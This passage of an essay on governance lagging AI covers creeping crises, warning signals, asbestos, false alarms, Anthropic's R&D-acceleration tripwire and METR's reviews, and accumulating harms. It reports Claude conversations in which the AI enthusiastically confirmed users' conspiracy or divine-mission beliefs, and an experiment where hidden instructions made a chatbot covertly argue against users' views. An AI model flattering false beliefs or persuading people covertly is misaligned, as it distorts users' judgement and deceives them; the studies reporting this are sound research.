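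There is more disagreement about what the horizon means outside METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations give lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that discrepancy may come from the extrapolations rather than from METR's measurements, but it is a strong reason not to read the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in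 ordinary workplaces.

Governance has to keep up with what AI does in those workplaces. A model could become ten times better at long programming tasks in a year without creating any new problem for a school inspector, while a slight improvement on a narrow task, such as finding weaknesses in hospital software, could create a serious problem.

### What would it mean to keep up?

Ideally, one would show that the gap is widening by measuring both technology and governance and tracking the difference. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even technology lacks a proper scale. Each extra degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of warming, whereas an extra point on an AI test might reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Test scores usually rank models correctly, as Lewis acknowledges, but they don't establish how much better one model is than another.

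Governance has no scale either, and it shares no unit with technology, so 150 state laws cannot be subtracted from a time horizon of 27 hours. Kim's curves avoid this problem by running from 0 to 1, but half of the technology's eventual spread is not equivalent to half of the institutions' eventual coverage. Putting real figures on the institution curve would first require a definition of full coverage, and there is no agreed definition of adequate governance for AI.

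Dates are the most promising common unit, since inventions and responses both have them, and they allow comparison with the past. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and Ogburn's injured workers waited about half a century. The first enforceable rules of the AI Act applied 2.2 years after ChatGPT. By this measure, European legislators have been quick to deal with AI, which counts a little against the idea that institutions are always getting slower. But three very different cases cannot settle the question, and warnings about AI long predate ChatGPT.

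The risk from a regulatory delay depends partly on its length and partly on whether people are exposed to the technology in the meantime. A company generally cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and an airliner needs a safety certificate before it carries passengers. If the regulator takes an extra year, patients may go without a useful drug, but the public is not exposed to an unapproved one. Most AI products go on sale before regulators have assessed them, so a year's delay to the AI Act leaves the public exposed for another year.

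Governments can define what is fast enough for narrow tasks. EU privacy law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator once it becomes aware of a serious breach of personal data. The law would not have covered the Medicare breach, which happened in Australia and apparently exposed no personal records, but it provides a standard for comparison. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting that incident, nearly ten times as long. Parliaments have no equivalent deadline for acting once they learn of a new technology, and it is hard to see how anyone could set one without first deciding how much harm people should accept while they wait.

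## Can warning signs be recognised and acted on in time?

A 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach can work because the organisation usually knows when it discovered the breach. With a slow danger, people may argue for decades about whether they have found anything. Warnings can fail because no signal appears before the harm, because the people in charge don't believe a reported signal, or because they believe it and still do too little. Better instruments help only with the first of these problems.

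### Why slow threats escape action

Most governments could see COVID-19 coming. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) recall in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that when the first European country had cases, the others took no measures. After the first deaths on the American West Coast, the mayor of New York told people to keep going to restaurants.

Boin and colleagues call this kind of threat a creeping crisis. It endangers values that a society widely shares, or systems on which life depends. It develops over time and in different places, and smaller "precursor" events give notice of it. Attention to it rises and falls, and authorities deal with it only partly or not well enough. In earlier work, Boin and the political scientist Paul 't Hart had sorted crises by how quickly they begin and end:

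| | Ends quickly | Ends slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Begins quickly | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| Begins slowly | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

The Cuban missile crisis unfolded quickly, with a clear beginning and end, and nobody involved doubted that it was urgent. Climate change develops slowly, and people can easily mistake the occasional disasters it causes, such as forest fires, for separate events.

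Boin and colleagues treat the growth of a threat and the attention people pay to it as separate processes, each of which can speed up, stall or reverse without the other. In two cases, political attention rose after a single death, although the danger had been about as large the week before. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, although Americans had been dying of it for years. Dutch experts had warned about organised crime for years, but politicians called for a broad response only in September 2019, the day after an assassin killed a lawyer who was representing a key witness.

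Dealing successfully with a symptom can make matters worse, because people stop worrying while the underlying problem keeps growing. Politicians who see the problem also have reasons to keep quiet. If they raise it, they may be asked why they did nothing earlier, and they may have no solution to offer. Society may also depend on whatever causes the threat. Boin and colleagues mention cheap antibiotics, cars and big data, and conclude that a society can recognise a creeping crisis and in effect decide to live with it.

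The definition of a creeping crisis includes the failure to respond, so a slow threat no longer counts as one if authorities deal with it properly, as they eventually did with ozone loss. The concept helps explain how societies fail to act on slow threats, but it can't show how often they fail.

#### Shifting baselines

People can also miss a slow change because they compare the present with too recent a past. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks were smaller by the time the next generation started work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal.

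Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year and a scientist's career lasts 35 years. Each scientist sees the stock fall by about half, which is alarming but perhaps manageable. Over three successive careers it falls by 88%, but no single scientist sees the whole decline. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported interviews with 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, because the younger fishers had never seen the other species in large numbers.

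Someone whose first phone already reported its owner's location has no memory of an earlier norm of privacy to compare with. Written records are the obvious remedy, if someone began keeping them early enough. This is often possible in principle with a new technology, because it began recently, but people have to decide what to record before they know what will matter.

#### The normalisation of deviance

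Experts who watch a hazard closely can get used to it too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to them, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They investigated, concluded that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. One of the worst cases occurred during a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C).

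The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. The forecast for the morning was much colder. The engineers' evidence about temperature was patchy, NASA managers challenged it, and the company's managers reversed the advice. A seal failed and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan found that managers had on the whole followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before it, and every safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was harmless. But safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that all of the shuttle's 24 earlier flights returned safely.

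The Nimrod's fuel leaks and the Titan submersible's strain readings fit the same pattern. In all three cases, the people who saw the warning sign had learned to regard it as normal.

### Can statistics reveal a tipping point?

One reason to use a statistical test is that people can get used to bad news. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed one in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review in the journal Nature. The review covered systems that can change abruptly after a long period of apparent stability, such as a clear lake that suddenly turns murky. Many such systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down.

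A ball in a bowl illustrates the idea. If someone nudges the ball in a steep bowl, it soon rolls back to the bottom. If the bowl slowly flattens, the ball's average position stays the same for most of that time and so gives no warning. But each nudge sends the ball further, and it takes longer to return.

The simplest mathematical version is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

where x is the system's distance from its normal state and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance left one step later. A larger φ means slower recovery. To find how widely x varies, let V be its variance and σ² the variance of the noise. Multiplying x by φ multiplies its variance by φ², and the noise then adds σ². If conditions are steady, the variance is the same at every step, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives

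V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

| φ | Share of a disturbance left after five steps | Variance, if σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.25 |

As φ, the correlation between one value and the next, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the average stays at zero and the disturbances get no larger. An observer could therefore look for growing fluctuations or for successive values becoming more alike.

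Researchers have detected early warning signals in at least one whole ecosystem. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake, using a neighbouring lake for comparison, and reported in 2011 that the signals had appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

#### Why the method is hard to use on societies

Growing fluctuations can have other causes. If the disturbances double in size, σ² and V both quadruple, even though the system recovers as quickly as before. The method also gives no warning of a single huge shock that makes a healthy system collapse, and some systems start to recover more slowly but never collapse.

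False alarms are a serious problem when collapse is rare. Suppose that 10 systems out of 1,000 are close to a tipping point, and that a test correctly identifies 8 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. Only 8 of its 107 alarms are genuine, or about one in thirteen. Such a test can still be useful if responding is easy, but no government will reorganise its economy over a warning that has only a one-in-thirteen chance of being right.

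Researchers tend to test warning signals on systems that are known to have collapsed. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed that this can mislead, and compared the error to the prosecutor's fallacy in court. They simulated populations whose conditions never changed, so none was approaching a tipping point, but some crashed by chance. The supposed warning signs appeared much more often in the populations that crashed than in the simulations as a whole. To crash by chance, a population first has to drift far from its normal size, into a range where it recovers slowly, and that looks like critical slowing down. A signal that seems reliable in past collapses may therefore do much worse on a system whose outcome is unknown.

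Societies also lack suitable data. With twenty yearly observations and a true φ of 0.5, an estimate is typically off by about 0.2, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance. More years would help only if the society stayed much the same, but statistics offices change their definitions and governments change their policies. Ecologists can measure chlorophyll and fish in a lake, but there is no agreed measure of a society's ability to absorb shocks, so this method cannot yet detect the thresholds in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating AI harms.

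### A hundred years of warnings about asbestos

Historical cases can show what people did with warnings much clearer than a rising variance. The EU's European Environment Agency collected such cases in two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). Gee and Greenberg's chapter on asbestos follows the mineral mainly in Britain.

| Date | What people knew | How the British authorities responded |
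|---|---|---|
| 1898 | The factory inspector Lucy Deane reports injured lungs and jagged dust particles | They ignored her |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and a London doctor describes a patient who said he was the last survivor of his workroom | An official inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| 1930 | A government study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers employed for 20 years or more | They issued the first dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions by 1968 |
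| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the normal risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers | They began to compensate for this cancer about thirty years later, and only if the worker also had asbestosis |
| 1960–64 | Researchers link asbestos, even after a few months' exposure, to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year | They set a new dust limit in 1969 that took no account of cancer |
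| 1986 | The World Health Organization's cancer agency concludes that all three types cause cancer, with no known safe level | They tightened the rules, then banned all asbestos in 1999 |

Deane was not a doctor, and nobody in government tried to refute her or to collect the death statistics she said would settle the matter. The London doctor told the 1906 inquiry that factories now took considerable care to control dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Nobody checked his claim, or the patient's story that all his workmates had died at about thirty.

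The same reassurance was repeated in every later decade, and the long delay before disease appeared made it hard to disprove. Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure and mesothelioma after about 40. By the time doctors could measure the harm done by dust in 1930, factories were cleaner, and companies could say that the figures reflected conditions that no longer existed. Testing that claim would take another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Even asbestos workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party, forgetting those who had died, a mistake Deane had warned against in 1898.

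The government took 32 years after Deane's report to establish the danger of asbestos, and another 69 to ban it. The cancers were discovered only during that second period, so part of the delay was not inaction on a known risk. But most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, and the ban took another 35 years. Substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, but industry cartels worked to keep them out. Asbestos also remained cheap because its price left out the cost of the illness, which fell on workers, families and health services. Doll's findings were published even though a manufacturer's directors tried to suppress them.

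Gee and Greenberg estimate that asbestos will eventually cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. They cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, once the evidence on mesothelioma was widely accepted, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the country between 1969 and 2030.

### How often are warnings false?

All fourteen cases in the 2001 volume were real dangers that authorities had neglected. Books about disasters tend to leave out false alarms, so a reader could wrongly conclude that warnings are nearly always right. Boettiger and Hastings identified this selection problem. The European Environment Agency acknowledged the gap and included a chapter on false alarms in the second volume.

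For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged cases of needless regulation. They found 88, and counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose it.

Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms that had led to unnecessary regulation. In about a third, such as acid rain, the risk was real. In another third, such as long-term mobile phone use, scientists had not settled the question when Hansen and Tickner wrote. In the rest, no regulator had acted on the alarm, critics had considered only one of several risks, or removing one risk would have created another.

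Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution. That conclusion depends heavily on their criteria for a false alarm. A critical article published by Cambridge Network, a British business network, objects that an environmental campaign can't count as a false alarm under their definition unless a government acts on it, and that the confidence level is the researchers' own judgement. For example, the false warning that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but the case is not among their four false alarms because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

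Four in 88 is therefore not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. Comparing the four false alarms only with the roughly thirty real risks gives about one in eight. Most of the 88 came from a few books by critics of regulation, who had every reason to choose the weakest warnings, so this gives some support to Hansen and Tickner. But two of the four false alarms were about natural threats, a maize disease and an influenza virus. The other two, about the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation, provide very little evidence about new technology. Allan Mazur took a fairer sample in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He examined 31 health warnings about technologies from the 1950s and 1960s, looking for features visible at the time, such as who raised the alarm and their biases, that distinguished the true warnings from the false. He found useful hallmarks but no certain way to tell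 them apart.

Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one died. The US government set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss as large as the smaller of these, the spending was justified as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. No pandemic came, but 40 million people had received the vaccine and the programme had caused some deaths.

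One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials dismissed this because distribution would take too long. Their objection was fair, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks. Still, a response in stages would have done less harm if the warning proved false.

### Canaries and tripwires for AI

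If people get used to bad news and argue over what counts as a warning, it may help to agree on the warning signs in advance. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed this for AI in 2020, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before people did. An AI canary is a milestone that would suggest much larger advances may be coming.

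Cremer and Whittlestone propose finding canaries, or early warning signs, by asking experts from several fields to list the abilities that current AI systems lack and draw arrows from each ability to the others it would make easier. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate because progress on it could lead to progress on many others. The method relies on experts judging these dependencies correctly, and AI has often surprised them.

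A tripwire differs from a canary in that it pairs the warning with a response fixed in advance. AI companies began to adopt tripwires in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within eight months. Broadly, each framework lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company intends to take if its models reach them. The company itself sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

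#### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. In the second case, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

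In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and found its evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied too heavily on a small staff survey and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

The next report, published in August, said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that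 the public report had understated the acceleration.

The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but the difference is about eleven days of progress a year, and no one can measure the pace of research that finely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up since October 2025, a closely related quantity, as roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a company could honestly report for a long time that it had probably not reached two.

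In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a revision on 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

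A good reason to let expectations count is that test results come from finished models, so they reflect research from months earlier. A company that needs a year of data to confirm that its pace of progress has doubled will by then have made two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. But outsiders can't check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic has not said publicly which models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects.

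Some signals were missing altogether. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that models scored so close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. The report also disclosed that a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

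The response is still being developed. According to Zinner, the policy calls for close recording of important development work, AI systems that look for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems, more security research and regular checks on alignment. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Slowing development is not among the company's own plans that Zinner lists. The public heard about the acceleration quickly, since AP (2026) reported METR's finding on the day it came out.

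This tripwire did some good by giving METR something definite to examine and prompting Anthropic to make a statement it might otherwise have avoided, though the legal duty not to mislead investors may have influenced that statement just as much. The tripwire has not yet shown that crossing a threshold leads a company to make a significant sacrifice.

### Where warnings most often fail

In the historical cases, the most common failure is that people believed a warning but did too little about it. Most of the years in the asbestos case came after the government had accepted that the dust was dangerous. Smoking and climate change are similar, and so were the industrial injuries that Ogburn studied, which nobody disputed. Disbelief is the next most common failure, and it is often hard to separate from inaction, because doubt is convenient for anyone who would have to pay. Hansen and Tickner point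 to leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to call on if someone linked their products to a hazard.

Cases with no signal look rare partly because of how people collect them. A book about early warnings can't include disasters that gave none. The Mars Observer engineers had no sensor for the vapour that probably destroyed their probe, and Australian officials did not know for 83 days that an AI agent had entered the Medicare portal. Yudkowsky and Soares also fear missing signals most from superintelligent AI, for which the history of asbestos may be a poor guide. That history is probably a good guide to slower harms, where giving someone the duty, the money and the motive to respond will achieve more than further research into warning signs.

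Whether people act on a warning seems to depend heavily on their motives. By 1918, thirteen years before Britain's first asbestos rules, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They had no better science than the factory inspectors, but they would have had to pay the claims. Insurers later forgot the danger, and in the early 1990s American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos, brought Lloyd's of London close to collapse.

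## Do small harms add up to an irreversible loss?

Harm can add up to an enormous loss of life without coming anywhere near an existential catastrophe. The deaths from asbestos were irreversible, but the countries that had used it recovered, as did Lloyd's of London from its asbestos losses. Small harms would lead to an existential catastrophe only if they accumulated, interacted and left no realistic means of recovery.

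There is good evidence that some harms accumulate for decades. The evidence that they interact is much patchier, and the claim that a whole society could permanently lose its future this way is still theoretical.

### Accumulation, interaction and recovery

Whether harm accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. In the simplest case,

damage next year = (1 − r) × damage this year + h

where h is the new harm each year and r is the share of existing damage that society repairs. If r is 10%, the damage levels off at h/r, or ten years' worth of harm, and about half of it is gone seven years after the harm stops. If r is zero, the damage grows for as long as the harm continues and never falls.

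Harms interact if one makes another worse. Suppose a society collapses only if three independent safeguards all fail in the same crisis, and each fails one time in ten. The chance of collapse is then 0.1%. A harm that doubles the failure rate of one safeguard raises the chance of collapse to 0.2%. Three such harms, each weakening a different safeguard, raise it to 0.8%, twice the 0.4% found by adding up their separate effects.

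Recovery is the hardest of the three to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable. It also matters whose loss it is, since a society can recover from damage that is permanent for the people who suffered it.

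### Side effects that nobody chose

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an essay on why deliberate acts have effects that nobody intended. One reason is ignorance, and another is error, as when people assume that whatever worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may commit them to an act regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change people's behaviour so that the prediction no longer comes true. Merton did not assume that unanticipated effects are bad, and some are welcome.

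Small harms often accumulate even when people know the danger. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use would produce resistant bacteria. Doctors and patients still had infections to treat that day, and this "immediacy of interest" explains much of the careless use that followed.

In "On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution", the opening chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industrial countries were moving from disputes over who gets the wealth to disputes over who bears the risks of producing it. Many of these risks are invisible to the people exposed to them. Pesticide in milk, unlike an open sewer that people can smell, has to be detected in a laboratory.

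Beck saw that testing products one at a time misses a person's total exposure. People breathe some pollutants, drink others and eat others, so "the insignificances can add up quite significantly". He also explained why nobody feels responsible. Farmers overuse fertiliser because they need large harvests to survive, chemical companies sell what the authorities allow, and the authorities do not do the farming. But Beck also described a "boomerang effect", in which the risks eventually reach the people who profit from them, giving even the powerful a reason to correct the problem. Theories of steadily accumulating damage sometimes overlook this.

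### Antibiotic resistance

A course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones with fewer competitors. Suppose, using invented figures, that for every 1,000 patients who take a drug, it prevents one hospital stay among them but later causes two among other people because resistance spreads. A doctor who considers only the patient in the room should prescribe it. A million such prescriptions would prevent 1,000 hospital stays and cause 2,000.

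The accumulated damage is large. According to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics that the World Health Organization monitors. These figures are rough because 48% of countries sent no data and about half of the rest lacked reliable data systems. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* cites an estimate that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and a forecast of 1.91 million a year by 2050 if nothing changes.

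The harms also interact. When bacteria become resistant to one drug, doctors use the next one more, which gives bacteria more chances to become resistant to that too. More than 40% of *E. coli* and 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two common causes of bloodstream infection, now resist the drugs doctors would normally choose first. Doctors then turn to stronger drugs called carbapenems, and resistance to those, once rare, is becoming more frequent.

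#### Does resistance go away when people stop using a drug?

Resistance often has a cost for bacteria, such as slower growth. If so, susceptible bacteria should gradually replace resistant ones once people stop using the drug. Suppose 80% of bacteria are resistant at the start, or four resistant ones for every susceptible one. What happens next depends on how quickly that ratio falls:

| Yearly fall in the ratio | Resistant after 5 years | Resistant after 10 years |
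|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 76% | 71% |
| None | 80% | 80% |

All three patterns have rough counterparts in the real cases that Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, has collected, which include a malaria drug as well as antibiotics:

| Drug and place | Change in use | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroquine for malaria, southern Africa | Countries abandoned it, starting with Malawi in 1993 | From nearly 100% to zero in large areas |
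| Avoparcin in chickens, Denmark | Banned in 1995 | From about 75% to 5% or less within a few years |
| Macrolides, Finland | Cut by about half in the 1990s | From 19% in 1993 to 8.6% in 1996 |
| Trimethoprim, one Swedish county | Cut by about 85% for two years | Slight fall |
| Sulfonamides, United Kingdom | Cut by 98% in the 1990s | None; still high in 2004 |

Pennings looked for successes, and notes that researchers may not publish failures or even notice them. The table therefore shows that reversal is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

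Antibiotic resistance can persist after drug use stops, partly because bacteria can adapt to the slower growth it causes instead of losing the resistance. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes a classic experiment in which biologists grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* without the drug. The bacteria stayed resistant because they acquired further mutations that restored their growth. Resistance does not always persist, however. In *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion*, Dunai, Spohn and colleagues (2019) found that it frequently declined within 480 generations.

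People can also reduce resistance without giving up a drug. In the early 1990s nearly 20% of tuberculosis cases in New York City were resistant to several drugs, partly because patients stopped treatment too soon. The city hired case workers to watch patients take their pills each day. It also improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and its main jail. The number of patients watched daily rose from fewer than 50 in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994, and the resistant share of cases fell.

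Antibiotic resistance accumulates and interacts with other dangers, but it is hard to reverse rather than irreversible. The death toll also depends on factors such as vaccination, infection prevention and access to care, which largely explain why deaths from resistant infections among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021. Losing every antibiotic would not by itself end civilisation, since people lived without these drugs until the twentieth century. But it would make surgery, childbirth and cancer treatment much more dangerous, and would leave society weaker in a pandemic or a war.

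### Leaded petrol

Beck complained about a 1985 report in which German government advisers called the population's exposure to lead, much of which came from petrol, harmless "on average". He compared this to saying that two men have eaten an average of one apple each when one man has eaten both.

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the wider harm would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research. For the next few decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research.

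The US government began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the fuel first went on sale.

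In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to this lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each on average. Nobody would notice a loss of 2.6 points in one person. But IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if everyone lost 2.6 points, the share of people below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 3.4%, an increase of nearly half. Actual losses were uneven, and the total is uncertain because the estimate combines old exposure records with studies of how lead affects children.

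Much of the damage leaded petrol did to children was permanent, but society could recover because refineries could make petrol without lead, and people's exposure fell quickly once they did. The case also counts against a stronger version of the accumulation argument, in which harm weakens society's ability to correct itself until correction becomes impossible. Lead affected the minds of the people who had to deal with the problem, but they still dealt with it, though very late.

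### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

The largest study of individual harm from AI is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that protects users' privacy. The first two authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the main paper on gradual disempowerment.

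By their definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could convince them that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into putting the economy ahead of a forest they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

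A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation severe when a person rated it moderate and still meet it.

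About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to encourage false beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In these conversations, the AI had often enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software.

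Fewer conversations showed harm that had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values. For instance, some had sent a partner a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never return to the conversation to say so.

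Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. AI may have become more harmful, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Cases of visible harm rose in the summer and then fell.

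Users rated potentially harmful conversations more favourably than average. Those who had adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, while those who regretted an action gave much lower ones. If developers trained AI to earn good ratings, this could create a feedback loop. Sharma and colleagues tested one step of the loop. They used a scoring program, of the kind developers use in training, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to the same prompt. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

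This is good evidence that AI sometimes harms people's judgement, but it reveals little about whether these harms add up, because the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They also did not measure whether people recovered.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more directly whether small effects add up in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had registered voters in three American states use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot,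 and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point effect could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

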